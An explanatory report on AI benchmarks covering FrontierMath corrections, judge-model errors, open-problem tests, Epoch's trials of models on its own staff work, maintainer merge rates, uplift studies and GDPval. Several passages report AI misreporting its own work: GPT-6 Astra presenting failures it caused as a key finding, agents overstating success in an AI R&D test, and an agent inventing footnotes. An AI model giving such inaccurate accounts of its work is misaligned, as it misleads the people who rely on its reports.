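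OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. It also points out that AI has made faults much easier to find, since agents can read the code and run the checks for hundreds of tasks. OpenAI's findings are easier to believe because it was criticizing one benchmark it had helped to make and another it had recommended, although it has an interest in the results of auditing tests that rank its own products.

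### FrontierMath before the correction

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in late 2024, the leading models solved fewer than 2% of its problems. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems for the benchmark, and nearly all of the problems remain unpublished. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can run Python code as it works. It submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula, and gets one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise.

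The first version of FrontierMath grew to 350 problems, with 300 in Tiers 1–3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4. In July 2025, Grok 4 solved one of the 48 private Tier 4 problems (2%). GPT-5 Pro later set a record of 13%. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* comparison, it solved one more problem than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a difference that was not statistically significant.

FrontierMath Tier 4 has so few problems that ordinary errors can noticeably change a score. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page records that Gemini 3 Pro scored 19% and that three of its 48 attempts counted as wrong because the connection to the model kept failing. Those three were worth up to 6 percentage points. In January 2026 Epoch repaired two Tier 4 problems. For one, the grader had been rejecting correct answers, and all five models that gained credit were versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 or GPT-5.2. The other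 contained an error, and of the stronger models Epoch re-tested, only two versions of GPT-5.2 solved the corrected problem. Each repair was worth about 2 percentage points, as much as the gap that had decided the earlier record. Epoch also found a mistake in one of the public sample problems. Several models had correctly answered the question as printed, but its author had meant to ask a different one.

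A further complication is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI then had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, with solutions to 237 of them, and 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, with their solutions. If this access had helped OpenAI's models, they should have done better on the material the company held. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those Epoch had kept back. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the larger one is in the opposite direction from what a leak would produce.

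### The June 2026 correction

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human reviewers then checked the flagged problems, and Epoch released a second version on June 12. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that this version addressed errors in 42% of problems. In Tiers 1–3, it corrected 123 problems and removed five. In Tier 4, it changed 19 of the 50 problems, correcting 12 and removing seven.

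A wrong answer key in mathematics nearly always lowers scores, because a model is very unlikely to reach the same wrong number by chance and FrontierMath has no loose checks that accept incomplete answers. The share of faulty problems therefore gives a rough idea of how much the old scores understated the models' ability. The highest possible score on Tiers 1–3 would have been about 57% if every error had made its problem unanswerable, and about 67% if only a third of the problems had been unanswerable. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on the old version would then mean that it was solving between 75% and 87% of the answerable problems.

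The errors also affect how to read older forecasts, because some problems that seemed out of reach were wrong. Epoch AI's *AI in math* page lists an analysis from October 2025, when models had collectively solved 57% of the problems at least once. Epoch estimated that less than 70% of the benchmark was within reach of the models available at the time.

The correction also means that old and new scores are not directly comparable. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on the old Tier 4 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on the new one, a difference that reflects both better models and corrected problems. The effect on rankings is harder to determine, because that requires running the same models on both versions. The two January repairs benefited only the models strong enough to have answered correctly in the first place, so a correction may well widen the gap between the leading models and the rest.

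### Forty problems out of 41

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of the second version. This tier has 43 problems, two of them public, so each of the 41 private problems is worth 2.4 percentage points. The scores in OpenAI's announcement are consistent with a 41-problem test.

| Model | Tier 4 score | Problems solved, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 |
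| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 |

Four of the five scores match a whole number of problems exactly, and GPT-5.6 Sol's is within a tenth of a point. This also suggests that the test included the problems Epoch keeps from OpenAI, because the problems OpenAI has would have been too few to produce a score of 97.6% in a single run.

Astra solved four more problems than either Fable model. If those four were the only problems on which Astra and Fable 5.1 differed, two equally good models would still produce a split that one-sided by chance one time in eight. Claude Opus 5, ten problems behind, is clearly weaker on this test. Tier 4 can no longer show whether any future model is better than Astra, because only one problem is left to solve.

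Progress from Grok 4's single problem to this point took about 14 months. Without the correction, scores might have levelled off much earlier, somewhere above 60%, and people could easily have taken that for the limit of what models could do.

### When the judge is the limit

FrontierMath avoids one source of error by using a program to compare answers. Many mathematics benchmarks use a model judge instead, because two correct answers can be written quite differently. *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026) examined one such benchmark, Omni-MATH, a set of 4,428 olympiad problems on which the best models scored around 85%.

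A mathematician first reviewed all the problems and edited 14.6% of them. Automatic grading was unsuitable for 247 problems, including some of the edited ones. One was to find the perimeter of "the figure shown", but the figure was missing. GPT-5 replied that it needed the figure, and the judge marked this wrong. Other problems required an estimate, which the original contest scored by how close it was to the correct answer. One of GPT-5's estimates would have earned 18.44 out of 20 points in the contest but was marked wrong. Another problem was to find the smallest positive integer that appeared in no problem at a particular contest, which nobody could work out without the contest papers. GPT-5 answered it correctly, which suggests contamination.

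The researchers set those 247 aside and had five models answer the remaining 4,181. Two judges graded the answers: Omni-Judge, a small model that the benchmark's makers had trained to do this, and GPT-5 mini. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first under GPT-5 mini but not under Omni-Judge. Omni-Judge's score for Gemini was lower than GPT-5 mini's by 3.3 points on the easiest quarter of the problems and by 12.0 points on the hardest quarter. But on the hardest problems, Omni-Judge gave GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking higher scores than GPT-5 mini did. Because the error varies this much between models, adding the same correction to every score can't remove it.

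Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 GPT-5 answers on which the judges disagreed to find out which judge was right. Excluding cases where the problem or its answer key was at fault, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time. That rate applies only to disputed answers, and the judges agreed on about 92% of GPT-5's answers. But an 8% disagreement rate is still serious, because the best models fail only about 15% of the problems on this benchmark.

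Mostly, Omni-Judge failed to see that two answers were the same. In one problem the answer key gives a sum, and GPT-5 had worked it out as a single expression:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min(n+1-i,\ 2i-1) = \left\lceil \frac{n(n+1)}{3} \right\rceil$$

The brackets on the right mean rounding up to a whole number. For *n* = 3, the left side is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 and the right side is 12/3 = 4. Proving that they agree for every *n* takes some mathematics, and a judge that can't do it will mark a correct answer wrong. This will happen more often as models get stronger and problems get harder.

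A better judge does not solve every problem, since 14 of the 100 disputed cases came down to errors in the benchmark itself. In one, the key lists four pairs of integers for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*², but it omits others, such as 9 and 2, where 17 divides 85. GPT-5 had described all the pairs, but GPT-5 mini marked its answer wrong because it was instructed to treat the key as correct. The study also covered only disagreements, so any answer that both judges misgraded went unnoticed.

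### Unsolved problems as a benchmark

Unsolved problems avoid some of these faults, because they have no answer key that could be wrong and no solution that a model could have memorized. Epoch AI released a pilot set of 14 such problems, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, in January 2026. Mathematicians contributed them from their own research, along with guesses of how long the best-placed expert would need to have an even chance of solving each one. The guesses ranged from a few weeks to ten years.

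One problem asks for a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular kind of symmetry, the Mathieu group M<sub>23</sub>. No known method can find such a polynomial, but a program can quickly test any that a model proposes. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that an AI system has since solved one of the problems in the set, a conjecture that Will Brian and Paul Larson published in 2019 and tried several times to prove.

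This design excludes most open questions in mathematics, because they call for a proof rather than an object that a program can test. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that Epoch removed two of the problems in July 2026 because their checking programs were not reliable enough. They also report that 10% to 40% of the set may have no solution of the required form, so it is unclear how many of the problems can be solved. Epoch also removes each problem once someone solves it, so the set gives no score for comparing models. Credit for solutions is difficult to assign too. In September 2026, Epoch introduced the label "human + AI" after several people had solved problems by directing a model closely.

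Epoch released FrontierMath Erdős that same month to try to fix some of these problems. It consists of 68 of the hundreds of problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, chose ones he considered both important and difficult. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Because a disproof counts as a solution, a model can still solve a problem whose conjecture is false. Every model gets one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours.

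GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and four other leading models solved none. These scores are too close together to compare the models reliably, as on a saturated test, except that they cluster near zero instead of near the maximum. A difference of two problems could easily be due to chance. The result is more informative about what Astra can do. Adamczewski and Bloom put the cost at roughly $10,000 per solution, for problems that would each merit a paper in a high-level journal.

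The score also depends heavily on the budget. In further attempts, some with more money, Astra solved three more problems. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. One of the three was the first problem on Bloom's list, a conjecture Erdős posed in 1931, which Astra disproved. Astra had also disproved it during the official run, but that solution cost $405, so it did not count. Chance also affects the score. Astra solved one problem in all six of its attempts and two others in only one attempt out of three.

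Writing a proof in Lean can take much more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model had settled in 18 pages of ordinary mathematics. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a result that the written proof could cite. A model may therefore have the right idea and still score zero.

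By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 open problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Those solutions will end up in training data. Epoch can exclude problems solved before a model's training cutoff, but each exclusion shrinks a test that is already small.

The First Proof project uses problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, so each has a known solution. Human referees can judge more than whether a proof is correct. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) reported that the best of five systems had solved nine of ten problems and that the five between them had solved all ten, so the test may not be useful for long as a measure of correctness. The referees were less impressed by the writing. GPT-6 Astra, working alone, got seven proofs right, but only four of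 its ten solutions cited earlier work adequately.

All of these tests start from a question that a mathematician has already chosen. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that finding the right question is often the harder part of research, and cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds it much harder to discover what the crucial intermediate results should be than to prove them. A model could solve all 68 of Bloom's problems without having to find the right question itself.

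## How well do benchmark scores predict performance at real work?

Benchmark scores are a reasonable guide to whether a new model is better than an old one, but they predict poorly whether it can finish a particular job. Some of the most direct evidence comes from Epoch AI, which tried leading models on its own staff's work in October and November 2026.

### Epoch AI's tests on its own work

For the October test, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks of the kind its employees do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list five task areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new hire would get. It made one attempt at each task, without human help. Graders marked the results against the criteria Epoch applies to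 its employees' work, and a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, write that all of this work would have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted it. The models did best at coding and data analysis, where the goal is clear. They did worse when they had to infer a standard from examples or decide what mattered. Fable 5.1 had many samples of Epoch's graphic style, but its chart was too crowded for its point to be clear, while a human designer's was clean and simple. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

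Epoch AI had tried something similar on a smaller scale in February. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes three pieces of work that the researcher Anson Ho gave to AI tools. Claude Code rebuilt the web interface of an economic model with more than forty parameters, but many of the rebuilt version's predictions were far from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article from data that Ho supplied. After two rounds of feedback and about forty comments, the draft still had so many small errors that Ho preferred to start from scratch. The last task, which takes Ho about two hours of tedious work, was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to Substack, a newsletter platform. ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, copied the main text to Substack but made up the footnotes.

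*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. Again, none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt.

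The 17-point gap shows that two models can look equal on benchmarks and differ a good deal at one organization's work, but it is weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general. On a test the size of October's, a 60-point lead on three tasks could produce nearly the whole gap. Other tests of professional work rank the two models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, finance and law, though it describes the model as bad at software engineering.

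### Average scores and finished tasks

It is tempting to read a score of 65% as meaning that a model did 65% of the work. But a model that scores 65% on each of ten tasks has finished none of them to standard, and someone has to repair all ten. Another model might score 100% on four tasks and 35% on the other six. Its average is lower:

$$\frac{4 \times 100\% + 6 \times 35\%}{10} = 61\%$$

The model with the lower average has finished four tasks that need no further work, so most employers would probably prefer it to the model with the higher average.

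The same arithmetic gives the range of possibilities for any average score. If *A* is the average over all tasks and *u* is the average over the unfinished ones, the share of finished tasks is

$$F = \frac{A-u}{1-u}$$

With *A* = 61% and *u* = 35%, *F* is 40%, as in the example. Fable 5.2's average of 82% could go with any finished share from 0%, if its unfinished tasks also averaged 82%, to 82%, if its unfinished tasks all scored zero. The actual finished share was 0% for both Fable 5.2 and Astra, so the 17-point gap between their averages reflects how much repair their work needed rather than how much of it was ready to use.

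Even as a measure of quality, the average is hard to interpret because some rubric items are easier than others. In research planning, for example, Hong and colleagues report that models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into feasible experiments. The last third of the points may therefore take much longer to gain than the first two-thirds did.

Counting only finished tasks would have scored both models at zero and missed a real difference between them, much as pass/fail grading did in the coding contests that Dong and colleagues re-scored. Readers need both the number of finished tasks and the partial-credit scores. The standard was also strict because the models had only one attempt. Ho mentions usually getting lots of helpful comments on drafts, so an employee's first version might not earn 100% either.

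### Would maintainers accept the code?

SWE-bench uses automatic checks to stand in for the judgment of a software project's maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes to merge into the shared code. In practice, a repair would have to satisfy the maintainers too. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers to review repairs by AI agents, and the maintainers would not merge roughly half of those that passed the checks.

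The Decoder, a news site, reports that four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-generated patches. Reviewers are not always consistent and may reject good work, so METR also had them judge patches written by people and used those results as a baseline. If maintainers accepted 80% of the human patches and 40% of an agent's, for example, the agent's adjusted success rate would be 50%. METR's estimate of roughly half already includes this kind of adjustment. Results varied between models, and LeadDev, a trade publication, reports that maintainers would reject between half and two-thirds of passing patches.

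According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, the merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. Some of the rejected repairs were poorly written. Others broke unrelated code or failed to resolve the issue, so the checks had missed clear errors as well as poor style. That fits OpenAI's later finding that some checks in SWE-bench Pro covered too little of the requested feature. Weaker evidence, also from the summary, suggests that the merge rate was improving more slowly than the benchmark score, which would mean the score was becoming a worse guide to usefulness as it rose.

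The result is weak evidence of what today's agents can do, because the agents tested dated from mid-2024 to mid or late 2025. They also had no chance to respond to a reviewer's comments, as human programmers routinely do, and some of the rejected repairs might have needed only a small change. METR concludes that people who take benchmark scores at face value may overestimate how useful agents are without further feedback or better instructions, but it does not claim to have found a fundamental limit.

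### Do developers work faster with AI?

A model can fail a task on its own and still save time for the person using it, or pass and save none. An uplift study measures AI's effect by comparing how people work with and without it. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, according to the programmer Simon Willison, but the participants believed it had made them faster.

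That result applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR has since tried to update it. METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Among developers from the first study, METR estimates that AI cut working time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For newly recruited developers, the estimate is a 4% reduction, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own rules out that AI made no difference.

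Many developers had become so used to AI that they did not want to work without it, and some refused to take part for that reason. This is a more serious problem for the estimates than their width. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, therefore warns against posts that present the follow-up as proof of an 18% productivity boost.

This could make AI look less useful than it is. For example, AI might halve the time a developer needs for one kind of task and make no difference to another. If the developer holds back the first kind to avoid having to do it without AI, only the second kind enters the experiment and the measured effect is zero. METR, which is redesigning the study, thinks AI probably did speed up open-source developers by late 2025, and that the true effect could be much larger for the people and tasks missing from the data.

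Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's impressions, which the first trial showed to be unreliable. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said that AI had made them 3 times as fast. Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Some of the extra output may be work that would not have been worth doing by hand. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they had the earlier trial in mind. Looking back, respondents put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, a month when METR's experiment was recording a slowdown. The two studies covered different people and measured different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Still, self-reported gains should be adjusted downward, probably by a lot.

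A benchmark tests the model alone, while an uplift study includes the time people spend writing instructions, waiting, and correcting the model's output. A model's benchmark score could therefore improve without much change in its measured uplift.

### Getting easy questions right every time

An employer who stops checking a task needs the model to get it right consistently. Most benchmarks instead report the average accuracy of single attempts, or count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. The difference can be large. If a model has a 90% chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, then for four attempts

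$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1 - 0.1^4 = 99.99\%, \qquad P(\text{four successes}) = 0.9^4 \approx 65.6\%$$

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured this difference with questions that most people find easy. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The test, made by researchers at Google, has 544 questions in families of four, each with an original question and three close variants. The researchers kept an original only if it was simple, needed no special knowledge and would make a model's failure look absurd. At least one of five recent models also had to get it wrong at least once in four tries.

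The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and the variants in each family. They reached 100% when occasional success was enough, so they could solve the problems, but not dependably. The weakest model had a consistent score of 18.6%.

Stricter scoring also separated the top models more clearly. The top five were about 2 points apart on single tries, but their consistency scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies the leader as GPT-6.2 Astra. That model trailed Fable 5.2 by 17 points on Epoch's tasks, so dependable answers to short questions don't guarantee good results on long assignments.

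The scores don't give an error rate for ordinary office work either. The researchers selected questions that models had already failed, which makes the test harder than a random sample of easy questions would be. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text. A model should therefore make fewer elementary mistakes when summarizing written documents than when reading photographs or charts. The test also leaves out tools and multi-step work, where Kelly and colleagues consider reliability equally important.

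### Why success on a test may not carry over

Most academic benchmarks come without evidence that their scores predict performance at real work. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only about half of the benchmark papers gave any evidence of construct validity, and few of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The papers came from leading machine learning and language processing conferences, so obscure or careless outlets don't explain these gaps. The review warns that weak benchmarks can misdirect research and policy, and it includes a checklist for designing better ones. It does not measure how much scores overstate usefulness.

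Predicting performance at real work is difficult partly because people rarely receive complete instructions. They ask questions, look at a first draft and change their minds. OpenAI points out that the issues and repairs behind its coding tests came out of long exchanges between programmers and were never meant to be separate tasks. A benchmark maker can keep a vague request, which may make the test unfair, or clarify it, which removes a sometimes difficult part of the job. Epoch AI's Ho thinks benchmarks lean toward clean, narrowly defined tasks because developers need to run them automatically and often.

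Missing context causes similar problems. Claude Opus 4.5 had little information about Ho's preferences as a writer, and an agent repairing a software project may not have been told which kinds of changes its maintainers dislike. Companies can supply some of this information, as Epoch did in its October test. But Fable 5.1's crowded chart suggests that a model can be given plenty of good examples and still fail to pick up what makes them good.

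Open-ended work also calls for judgment about what is worth doing and whether a result makes sense. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a method for training AI models. Their target was to match the gain from a recent human-developed method, which they had never seen, that lets a model learn from its own earlier mistakes. The best agent ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing and achieved 15% of that gain. The agents also overstated their success. Scores on ordinary coding tests would not have predicted these results, because those tests set the goal and the agent only has to reach it.

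Small error rates matter more in long jobs. If a job has 20 steps, each with a 97% chance of going right, the chance of completing all of them without a mistake is 0.97<sup>20</sup>, or about 54%. This assumes that errors are independent and that the agent doesn't notice and correct them, though good agents often do. Some mistakes can't be corrected. While ChatGPT was copying Ho's article, the cursor hovered over the button that would have sent it, with garbled footnotes, to more than ten thousand subscribers.

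Somebody therefore has to check the work, and checking takes time. Let *T* be the time a person needs to do a task by hand, *c* the time to instruct the model and check its result, and *p* the chance that the result is acceptable. If the person does the task by hand whenever the model fails, the expected time is

$$c + (1-p)T$$

This saves time only if *c* is less than *pT*. For a two-hour task and a model that succeeds half the time, 30 minutes of instructing and checking brings the expected total to 90 minutes, a saving of half an hour. With 75 minutes of instructing and checking, the expected total is 135 minutes, which is slower than working without AI. A partly good result can reduce the time lost to failure if repairing it is quicker than starting over, but repairing Claude's article was not quicker.

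The calculation also suggests why usefulness may rise suddenly. Once a model is reliable enough that people stop checking every result, *c* also shrinks, and most of the two hours is saved. At that stage, a gain of a few rubric points could matter more than a much larger gain did earlier. Using models to check the results would lower *c* too, but in Hong's November test they chose their own output over better human work.

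### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks have a better record of tracking the direction of progress than of showing how well a model performs at a given moment. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that scores are highly correlated even across different fields, so a model that improves at mathematics has usually improved at other things too. One explanation is a general ability, somewhat like IQ in people. Another is that companies collect training data for each field separately and make sure every release improves in all of them. The difference matters for forecasting because a general ability should help with work that nobody has built a test for, while improvements made field by field may not.

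AI models have performed far worse at visual computer use than on METR's main tasks, but have improved at about the same rate. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes half the time. In February 2026, Epoch AI's Ho cited horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for the main tasks, so a model with a five-hour horizon on the main tasks could have one as short as three minutes for computer use. A high score on the main tasks would therefore have been a very poor guide to whether an agent could copy an article into Substack. But both horizons were doubling about twice a year. At that rate, computer use would trail the main tasks by roughly three years, so the main-task horizon could still have helped forecast progress in computer use.

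Scores on tests based on paid work have risen along with scores on ordinary benchmarks. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the share of freelance projects the best agent completed to a client's standard rose from 2.5% at the release of the center's Remote Labor Index to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5.

Epoch's October test originally included making a basic chart, but Hong and colleagues removed the task because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If testers remove tasks once models can do them, the headline result will tend to be that models finish nothing, however many jobs they have taken over in the meantime. A running count of removed tasks would give a fairer picture.

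Ho argues that OpenAI's GDPval, a test of professional tasks, is falling short as an early sign of automation because models matched human experts on it while the economic effects of AI remained muted. But a valid test could produce the same pattern if companies were slow to adopt the models. They may need to connect AI to their files, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and reorganize work around it.

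Even quick adoption might have modest effects at first, because a job consists of many tasks. If AI did a third of them instantly and the rest took as long as before, a worker's output would rise by at most half. People would then spend more time on whatever AI still did badly. Ho gives the example of podcast interviews. Even if a model could write better questions in advance, Epoch's hosts would still have to understand the answers and think of good follow-ups during the conversation.

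Surveys are consistent with slow but real adoption. People who use AI for work still mostly use it for only part of a task, according to Epoch AI's polling. In a separate Epoch AI survey, one in five workers said that AI did all or nearly all of some task that they or their team had previously given to a coworker or contractor. Data analysis was the most common such task, at 7.1% of respondents. These figures don't show whether people still do the remaining work because models can't do it or because nobody has tried using them for it.

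Epoch's researchers, who follow AI closely, tested models on their own work and gave them accounts and background information. They began using the one result that was good enough, so slow adoption can't explain why people there still do the other tasks. Slow adoption is a more plausible explanation in workplaces that have never run such a test, particularly for routine tasks like making basic charts.

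## How are tests of professional work built, and do they saturate too?

Tests of professional work replace exam questions with assignments like those people are paid to do, such as a budget, a legal memo or a sales proposal. Some of them saturate about as fast as general benchmarks. On GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than an expert's on just under half of the tasks in September 2025. About six months later, the best model reached 83%. Models still score well below the maximum on other work-based tests, mostly because those tests require complete results or include kinds of work that models do badly.

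### How GDPval chooses and grades its tasks

To choose occupations for *GDPval*, named after gross domestic product (GDP), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, labeled every task in the US Department of Labor's description of each occupation as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the total, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. They ended up with 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year.

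People who do these jobs, with an average of 14 years of experience, then wrote the tasks from their own past work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and a deliverable, the expert's own finished work. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours. At least three reviewers checked each task, and the writers revised it between reviews. The full set has 1,320 tasks, or 30 per occupation. OpenAI published 220 of them, five per occupation, and its reported scores come from this public set.

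To grade a model, an expert in the same occupation reviews the request and files, then ranks unlabeled pieces of work, including the human expert's and the model's. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which the model's work is ranked higher, and OpenAI's headline figure also counts ties. In the launch study, each model tried every task three times and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so scoring one model takes at least 2,000 hours of expert time.

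The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name.

### GDPval scores since the launch

Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model at launch, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues first described this as just over half of the tasks, then corrected it to just under half in a later version of their paper. Claude did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions.

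Some of the remaining gap was easy to close. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. The researchers wrote a general prompt instructing the model to check its files and view them as images before submitting. The squares disappeared, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. Presentation is part of professional work, but a gain like this is weak evidence that a model has improved at, for example, accounting.

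*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI figures that put GPT-5.3-Codex at 70.9% and GPT-5.4 at 83.0% by early 2026. A later leaderboard from Mercor, a company that supplies experts and training data to AI developers, lists four models between 84.5% and 86.0% on the public tasks. With 220 tasks, a score of 85% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so the differences between these four models are too small to rank them.

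OpenAI no longer features GDPval in its main announcements and left it out of the results it published for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The news site EconoTimes (2026) noted the omission because OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence in terms of economically valuable work. For professional work, OpenAI instead reported a score of 59.3% for Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a newer test of multistep assignments. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher on the same test in November.

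GDPval is still used in an adapted form. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* page lists GDPval-AA v2 as one of nine tests in the company's Intelligence Index, which OpenAI still reports. An earlier version, shown on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* in June 2026, rates models with Elo, a system from chess in which a player's rating depends on whom they beat. Claude Opus 4.8 was rated 1890 and GPT-5.5 1769. On the usual Elo scale, that 121-point gap means Claude Opus 4.8 should win about two out of three comparisons with GPT-5.5.

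Such a rating has no maximum, because a better model can always beat the current best one. Patwardhan and colleagues described GDPval as having no upper limit because stronger models could replace the human expert as the opponent. But a rating based only on contests between models no longer shows how their work compares with a person's.

### What a win rate is worth in working hours

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a model could save. In their simplest scenario, an expert reviews the model's work and does the task from scratch if the work isn't good enough. The expected time is the review time plus the share of failures times the time the task takes by hand, as in the earlier calculation of when checking is worthwhile. The win rate serves as the chance of success, and the few minutes the model takes can be ignored.

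Suppose a task takes a person 400 minutes and a review takes 100. With a win rate of 50%, the expected time is 100 + 0.5 × 400 = 300 minutes, a saving of 25%. With a win rate of 30%, it is 100 + 0.7 × 400 = 380 minutes, a saving of only 5%. The break-even win rate is 100/400, or 25%.

The actual averages were close to these round numbers, at 404 minutes for the work and 109 for the review. GPT-5 produced its deliverables about 90 times as fast as the experts did, but the estimated speedup was only 1.12 times once review and repairs were included. Using GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of its comparisons, would have made the experts slower.

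The expert could also ask the model to try again after each failure. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the expected time would eventually approach the review time divided by the win rate, which is 200 minutes at a 50% win rate and 333 at 30%. That assumption is optimistic for tasks the model can't do, where each retry only adds another review. It may be pessimistic for other tasks, because the expert can correct the instructions after seeing what went wrong.

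At higher win rates, reviewing the model's work takes up most of the remaining time. A model with an 85% win rate cuts the expected time to 160 minutes, of which 100 are review. Even a model that never failed would be only four times as fast as the expert unless reviews became shorter.

The estimate could err in either direction. It treats every losing deliverable as useless, but other experts who re-examined GPT-5's losses most often judged the work acceptable, though weaker than the human version. They also rated about 3% of the losses as catastrophic, for example because the work insulted a customer or gave a wrong diagnosis, and the estimate doesn't count the harm if a reviewer misses one. It also omits the time needed to write a precise request. In a separate experiment, the researchers cut the requests to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find the data.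 GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

### Why the Remote Labor Index gave such different results

A month after GDPval came out, another test of paid work, the Remote Labor Index, produced far lower scores. The Center for AI Safety developed it with Scale AI, a company that sells training data. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, the index's 240 projects come from 358 freelancers on the Upwork marketplace and are worth more than $144,000 in total. They cover 23 fields, including architecture, 3D modeling, video animation and data analysis. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with a professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of accepted projects is the automation rate. The best agent in October 2025, Manus, had a rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240.

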